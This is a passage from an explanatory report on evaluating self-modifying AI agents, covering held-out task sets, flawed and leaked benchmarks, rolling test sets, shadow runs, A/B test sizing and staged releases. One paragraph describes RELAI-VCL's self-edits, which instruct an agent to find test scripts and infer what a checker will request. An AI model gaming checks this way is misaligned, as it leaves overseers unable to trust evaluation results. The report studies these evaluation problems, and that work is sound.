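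When gains vary this much, a single group of tasks can determine whether the average is a gain or a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent handles ten equally common types of task, and a candidate gains 40 points on one type and loses 1 point on each of the others. It gains 3.1 points on average, but without that one type it would lose 1 point. The candidate is still better if the ten types stay equally common, but the average gives no reason to expect a gain on an eleventh type.

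### General changes and specific ones

In the Terminal-Bench experiment, performance on new tasks fell when GEPA added lessons about individual tasks and rose when Meta-Harness added general error handling. The rewrites that helped with weather forecasting were also general. These results suggest, but don't establish, that general changes transfer and task-specific ones don't.

Xu and colleagues' results fit this pattern less neatly. They had a language model classify the 915 changes that the agents kept in the six games. Only 14.2% of ACE's changes, 7.8% of AHE's and 36.5% of HyperAgents' seemed useful beyond a single game, yet many agents improved on other games. All of the advice ACE kept from the card battles counted as specific to that game, but ACE's score on the farm game rose from 0.997 to 1.123. More than half of the changes HyperAgents kept from the farm game counted as broader,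 but they made no difference to its card battles.

Classification errors may partly explain this result. The model's classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample, but the human labelers could see the model's answers. A change worded for a specific task can also affect behavior on other tasks. For example, advice to compare complete battle plans before choosing one may make an agent plan more carefully in other games too.

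A specific rule can also be exactly what future tasks need. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GDPevo*, test agents on business tasks governed by company rules that a model can't know in advance, such as when an invoice expires. Each of 24 groups has five training tasks, which reveal some of the rules, and five test tasks, which combine them in new ways. Agents that learned from the training tasks improved by up to 16.44 points on the test tasks. A rule about one company's invoices is useful for as long as the agent works for that company, and could be wrong for the next. (These gains say little about how much agents learn in general, since the researchers kept only groups in which a trial agent had improved after training.)

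Results also depended on what the agent learned from. Agents that saw the correct answers to the training tasks improved most reliably within a group, but what they learned could hurt them in other groups. Agents that saw only the scores of their own attempts transferred better. Zhou and colleagues compare learning from the answers to overfitting in supervised training. An agent that has the answers can write rules that reproduce them, and some of those rules may fit only the training tasks.

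A change that looks general may still depend on the benchmark. RELAI-VCL's edits include instructions to look for test scripts and work out what a checker will request. These instructions could help on any Terminal-Bench task where the agent can access the test files, including new tasks, but an agent helping a customer with a missing parcel has no test script to find.

None of these studies isolates the type of change as the cause. A direct test would remove one type at a time. Wang and colleagues could delete the three task-specific lessons from GEPA's prompt, keep its general checklist, and run both versions many times on the ten new tasks. If the shorter prompt did clearly better, the lessons were hurting performance. If not, the checklist, the particular tasks or chance would be more likely explanations. Until someone does this, an edit that looks general is worth testing before others,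 but it still needs to be tested before it is adopted.

### A practical check

Before an agent starts to modify itself, developers can set aside several groups of tasks that it won't see.

| Tasks to hold out | What a loss on them may reveal |
|---|---|
| Random tasks from the same weeks | Changes fitted to individual tasks |
| All tasks of one or two types | Changes that help only with familiar types |
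| All tasks from the most recent weeks | Changes that depend on conditions that no longer hold |

Randomly selected tasks should come from separate sessions, so that the agent hasn't already seen part of the same case. The held-out task types should require different tools or rules from the others, because the game results suggest that transfer can succeed in one direction and fail in another. Tasks from a later period may differ in several ways at once, so developers need results for each task type to tell what caused a loss.

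When developers hold out a whole type of task, the agent can't learn from its failures on those tasks. One solution is to run the self-modification process twice. In the first run, developers hold out one type, such as returns, and see how the agent's changes affect it. In the second, they include returns and produce the version they intend to release. The first run shows how the process tends to affect unfamiliar work, but the second version still needs its own test on random and recent tasks.

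These results can inform the decision. Suppose a candidate gains 4 points on random held-out tasks and loses 3 points on the held-out type. If 6% of future requests are of unseen types, as in the earlier Good–Turing example, and the candidate loses 3 points on those too, its overall gain is 0.94 × 4 − 0.06 × 3, or about 3.6 points. The candidate remains better until unseen types make up 4/7 of requests, or about 57%.

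That figure is uncertain. If the held-out type has 50 tasks and the two versions get different results on one in five, the standard error is about 6 points. The true loss could easily be 15 points, and the candidate would then be better overall only if unfamiliar types made up less than 21% of requests (4/19). Even a precise result for returns would only roughly predict the result for warranty claims, so holding out two or three types is better than collecting many tasks of one.

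Developers should report the gain for each task type alongside the average, and recalculate the average with each type left out in turn. If the gain disappears when one type is left out, whether to accept the candidate depends on how common that type will be.

Developers deciding on one finished candidate can leave it unchanged and repeat only its tests. If they want to know whether an agent can safely modify itself without supervision, they have to repeat the whole self-modification process from the same starting version, because each run may produce a different agent. At least one run should use the order in which requests arrived, and others should shuffle the independent tasks while keeping linked ones in sequence.

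Measuring a small average gain this way can take many runs. If the final scores of separate runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of 1.7 points. Even if the starting version's score were known exactly, it would take about 12 runs for an average gain of 1.75 points to equal two standard errors. A team that can do only three runs can still check the worst one. If that run's final score is below the starting version's, the agent shouldn't adopt its own changes without a separate test of each new version.

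Once results on a held-out group of tasks have guided an edit, a later gain on that group is no longer evidence that the improvement carries over to other tasks. The same is true of any reused set.

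## Keeping the set current and adding live evidence

A validation set becomes less useful as developers and agents learn from its scores, and as users' requests come to differ from the tasks in it. Replacing the tasks helps with both problems but makes scores harder to compare over time. If an agent scores lower on this quarter's tasks than on last quarter's, the agent may have got worse, or the tasks may have got harder.

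A fixed benchmark avoids this ambiguity. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on the same 50 tasks, with the same language model throughout. The share of tasks solved didn't improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text that determine what a model costs to run). If the tasks had changed with each release, the extra tokens could have come from longer tasks rather than from the harness. But all 50 tasks were bug fixes or similar changes to Python projects, and some releases may have added features that users wanted but such tasks don't require.

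A rolling set follows demand because developers regularly replace it with recent requests. Microsoft's *Convert agent traces into evaluation datasets (preview)* describes a tool that turns up to 1,000 recorded requests from chosen dates into a numbered version of a test set. Microsoft suggests a seven-day window and records from a single version of the agent. By default, the tool also removes trivial messages and near-duplicates so that common requests don't dominate the set. This makes the set more varied, but its mix of requests no longer matches actual demand. If 400 of 1,000 customers use almost the same words to ask where their parcel is, order status should still count for 40% of the score, so developers have to reweight the results.

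### A core, a dated sample and a collection of failures

Developers can keep three collections of tasks and report the results for each separately. A fixed core of a few hundred tasks shows how the agent has changed over a year. Developers can use a dated random sample of recent requests to estimate how well the agent does now. The third collection holds past failures, so developers notice if an old fault comes back.

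Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which the agent should pass almost every time. Once an agent has mastered a capability test, it can become a regression test. In its online academy, Anthropic also advises the team responsible for an incident to write a test for it and keep the test permanently. The suite should run whenever someone changes the agent's instructions or skills.

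Over time, this habit can fill a validation set with failures. Suppose the online shop's support agent scores 90% on an initial set of 100 random requests, and the shop adds ten failures a month. When the unchanged agent tries the added tasks again, it solves half of them. Its score on the combined set falls to 68% after one year and 62% after two, although customers get the same service.

The mix of failures and random requests can also reverse a decision. Suppose a candidate is 10 points better on tasks like the failures and 2 points worse on everything else. After two years, when the set has 240 failures and 100 random requests, the candidate scores about 6.5 points higher on the set. If only 5% of customers' requests resemble the failures, it does 1.4 points worse in use (0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.4).

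Past failures therefore work better as a separate check than as part of the average, but that check shouldn't require a perfect score. An agent that solves each of 240 such tasks 99% of the time passes all of them in only 9% of runs, so the requirement would block most updates that change nothing. It is better to rerun the failed tasks several times with both the current version and the candidate, and to block the candidate only if its success rate on them is clearly lower.

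### Scoring both agents on both sets

Suppose the current agent scored 80% on a sample of 500 requests from spring. In autumn, a candidate scores 76% on 500 new ones. It looks 4 points worse, but the two agents did different tasks. To find out what changed, the developers run both agents on both samples. The results, again invented, are as follows:

| | Spring sample | Autumn sample |
|---|---|---|
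| Current agent | 80% | 72% |
| Candidate | 83% | 76% |
| Candidate minus current agent | +3 points | +4 points |

The candidate is better on both samples. The apparent loss of 4 points combines a 4-point gain with tasks that are 8 points harder for the current agent:

76 − 80 = (76 − 72) + (72 − 80) = 4 − 8 = −4

A score can also rise because the test got easier, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, and it is just as easy to mistake that for an improvement in the agent.

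If the two agents get different results on one task in five, each gain has a standard error of 2 points, so the difference between +3 and +4 is too small to distinguish from noise. When the gains clearly have opposite signs, as with the earlier candidate that gained on the shop's past mix and lost on its future mix, the choice should usually be based on the recent sample. An exception is a seasonal shift that will soon reverse.

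Both samples must be runnable at the same time. Meta has to keep replacing its Harvest tasks because old ones stop running, so a team in that position should score both agents on both sets when it switches sets. The testing method must also stay the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026. Scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable, even on identical tasks.

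After several changeovers, developers can add up the gains from each to estimate the total improvement, but the errors accumulate. The sum of four independent gains, each with a standard error of 2 points, has a standard error of 4 points. The total will also tend to be too high if developers chose each candidate based on the same measured gain that they add to the total. Developers can also compare the first and latest agents directly on the fixed core, as long as its tasks remain sound.

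### How two fixed benchmarks aged

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers screened the tasks for flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score.

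At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't mention.

There are about 82 of those flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score was already close to that.

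OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, which it had learned from the project's release notes. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

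OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and that engineers identified 249 in a separate review. The company estimates that about 30% of the set is broken. If so, at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, because sound tasks make up only 70% of the set. Some broken tasks have such weak tests that an incomplete fix passes, while others can be passed only with a lucky guess or prior knowledge.

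The flaws were there from the start but mattered more as agents improved. If 16% of tasks are impossible, they account for about a quarter of an agent's failures when it scores 40% and four fifths when it scores 80%. Leaks can get worse with each new model, because its training data may include more copies and discussions of the tasks.

Repairing flawed tasks and preventing leaks does not make a validation set representative of users' requests. Even with every flaw repaired and nothing leaked, SWE-Bench Pro would still consist almost entirely of new features and bug fixes, which make up less than half of the messages in JetBrains' records. A perfectly representative sample of a company's own requests could still have bad tests attached, and its tasks could leak, for example if the agent's memory contains the original conversation.

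Flawed tasks, leaked tasks and an unrepresentative mix of tasks each need a different check. Reviewers can find flawed tasks by looking for correct answers that fail and wrong ones that pass. Developers can find leaks by asking a model to recall a task from a short hint. They can check the mix only by comparing it with production records. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private, which makes leaks less likely and may reduce flaws, but the mix can still differ from production.

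### Benchmarks that generate new tasks

Another way to keep a task set current is to have software write new tasks. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard. Its system, CUA-SEE, starts with 100 tasks from the fixed benchmark OSWorld. In each round, it examines how three agents did, then writes harder versions of the tasks or tasks that use software functions no earlier task used. It also writes a program to check each result.

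The average score of five agents fell from 60.6 in the first generated round to 47.5 in the fourth. Scores also fell for the two agents that had no influence on the new tasks, so CUA-SEE hadn't merely targeted the weaknesses of the other three. The tasks covered 464 software operations, up from 127 in the original set. On 400 runs by one agent, the checking programs agreed with human judges 84% of the time. The programs are useful for finding weaknesses, but their errors could easily hide a gain of a few points.

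CUA-SEE selects tasks for their difficulty, their coverage and how well a program can check them, not for how often users request them. Suppose 20 operations account for 80% of users' requests. A set that tests 464 operations equally often gives those 20 a combined weight of about 4%, so its total variation distance from the distribution of users' requests is at least 0.76. An agent could score badly on this set and still serve most users well.

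Wider coverage still helps because reweighting can't add missing types of task. A team could generate tasks for every operation and weight them by how often each operation occurs in its records. It would also have to check the tasks' difficulty, because CUA-SEE deliberately makes its tasks harder than the originals, and an agent may succeed on them much less often than on ordinary requests for the same operation.

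### Running a candidate out of sight

Some faults appear only in real use. In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code made it worse for some users. One was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April that told the agent to be less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, it lowered code quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Another fault affected only stale sessions. Anthropic's own staff were also using different builds from the public.

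Early user reports weren't clear evidence either. The changes affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, and Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Developers therefore need to plan how they collect live evidence.

The live test with the least risk for users runs the candidate alongside the current agent on incoming requests and shows users only the current agent's answers. The tasks are up to date and arrive in their true proportions, and both agents attempt the same ones. Developers still have to grade the candidate's answers, since no user reacts to them.

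This works well for an agent that answers questions in one step, but less well for one that acts. The hidden candidate mustn't pay a real refund, so developers have to block or simulate every action that changes something. After the first blocked action, the two agents may be in different situations. If the candidate asks the customer a question, nobody answers it. Running both agents in parallel also roughly doubles the cost and sends users' data through a second system. It can't show how users would respond to the candidate, because they never see its output.

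### Comparing groups of users

A randomized comparison is an A/B test that gives the candidate to randomly chosen users. It is the only one of these methods that can measure how an update affects users' behaviour as well as the agent's answers. It requires many tasks and exposes some users to a candidate that may be worse.

The usual standard is a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (80% power). If the success rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

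(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent tasks. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For success rates of 50% and 52%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 tasks per group. A 5-point difference takes only about 1,560. If both agents attempted the same tasks and got different results on one in five, about 3,900 tasks would be enough to detect 2 points.

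Tasks from the same user aren't independent, which raises the required number of tasks further. Suppose each user sends ten tasks, and the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same user is 0.1. The number then rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 18,600 tasks from 1,860 users in each group. Randomly assigning tasks instead of users would avoid most of this increase, but users would keep switching between agents and couldn't adapt to either.

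An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a week would need almost 20 weeks to collect even the 19,600 independent tasks across both groups. By then, the mix of requests could have shifted enough to change the result. The five coding harnesses in Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so even the slowest would have had about 30 releases in that time. Most teams can run such a comparison only for large changes, or for several small ones together.

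When outcomes are delayed, developers should decide in advance how long to follow each task and, in both groups, count only tasks that started at least that long ago. For example, if disputed charges can take 60 days to settle, early results will come mostly from easy cases, and a candidate that closes those quickly will look better than it is.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, developers give the candidate to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and restore the old version if something goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad update affects and quickly exposes obvious failures, such as a tool that no longer works. It is poor at detecting small drops in performance because, with 1,000 tasks a day, the first stage receives only about ten. If the first users are volunteers or employees, their requests may also differ from everyone else's.

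A stage can easily miss rare failures. If the candidate deletes a customer's account once in 10,000 tasks, a stage with 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Developers need about 30,000 tasks without such a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. They should therefore write tests for the worst failures they can think of and limit what the agent can do without approval, regardless of the early results.

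Rollback restores the old software but doesn't undo what the new agent did. The shop can reinstall the old agent in minutes, but it can't easily recover refunds that the new one paid by mistake. A fault that takes two months to surface may also appear long after developers have deleted the old version. Waiting between stages helps only if it lasts long enough for the important outcomes to appear.

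### Adopting changes without a representative set

Some self-modifying agents don't use a validation set. In Federation over Harness, agents on separate machines each work on their own tasks and write a short reflection on how it went. A central agent reads the reflections and rewrites both their shared harness and its own. It may check that the new code runs, but it sees no answer keys or benchmark scores. It produces one new harness per round, so it doesn't use resources on candidates that a test would reject.

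Yao and colleagues let the system learn from 23 everyday tasks for 15 rounds, then tested it on 124 tasks from a later edition of the same benchmark. On average, the final harness did better than a fixed one, scoring 92.86 compared with 84.80. On a different benchmark, it scored 78.44, compared with 56.60 for the fixed harness.

But the method depends on its initial instructions. In one variant, the agents uploaded raw logs instead of reflections, and the final harness scored 68.32 on the new tasks, about 16 points below the fixed harness. During that run, the score on the original tasks dropped to 68.72 in round 8 and recovered to 87.02 in round 12. The researchers could see the drop and recovery because they had benchmark scores that the system didn't. A company without those scores would have had to learn about the decline from its users.

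Yao and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that each update is an improvement. The method gives up protection against individual bad updates, and it only partly avoids the problem of representativeness, since the tasks that produce the reflections determine what the agent learns. If those tasks include no disputed charges, nothing would lead the central agent to prepare for them. Even an imperfect test set could help detect bad updates. One with 50 random tasks would reveal a 16-point loss in most cases.

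*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a test but builds it from failures. MOSS lets OpenClaw, a personal assistant, change its own source code. It collects parts of conversations that went badly, which it finds through regular scans or user complaints. A coding agent then writes a fix, and MOSS replays the collected requests several times in isolated copies of the new version. If the results are good enough, the user can inspect the planned change and decide whether to install it.

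After installation, MOSS checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three checks in a row succeed, MOSS makes the change permanent. Otherwise, it restores the old version. These checks only test whether the software is running and responding, so an assistant that answered every question wrong could pass them.

The test before installation also has gaps. MOSS compares new runs with stored records of the old version's failures and doesn't rerun the old version, so a failure that happened by chance can look like a fault the new version fixed. The set also contains no tasks chosen because the agent already handles them well. In the published example, the fix blocked one way of combining commands. This helped with the tasks in the batch, but it could break another task where the same combination had worked.

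That example raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.61 on four tasks, made up of two tasks in both Chinese and English. The researchers used the same four tasks to guide the change and measure its effect, so the result doesn't show whether the change helps on other tasks. The gain varied widely even between translations of the same task. On a restocking task, it was 0.70 in English and 0.24 in Chinese. The researchers also had the system approve the change automatically, so the experiment didn't test whether users make good decisions.

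User approval makes more sense for a personal assistant than for the shop's support agent. The assistant's owner sends all the requests, knows which ones matter, and may care more about fixing one recurring fault than about improving average performance. But few owners could read 177 added lines of code and tell what else the change might affect. MOSS could help them decide by running the old and new versions on a random sample of their past requests, including successful ones, and showing them the results before asking for approval.
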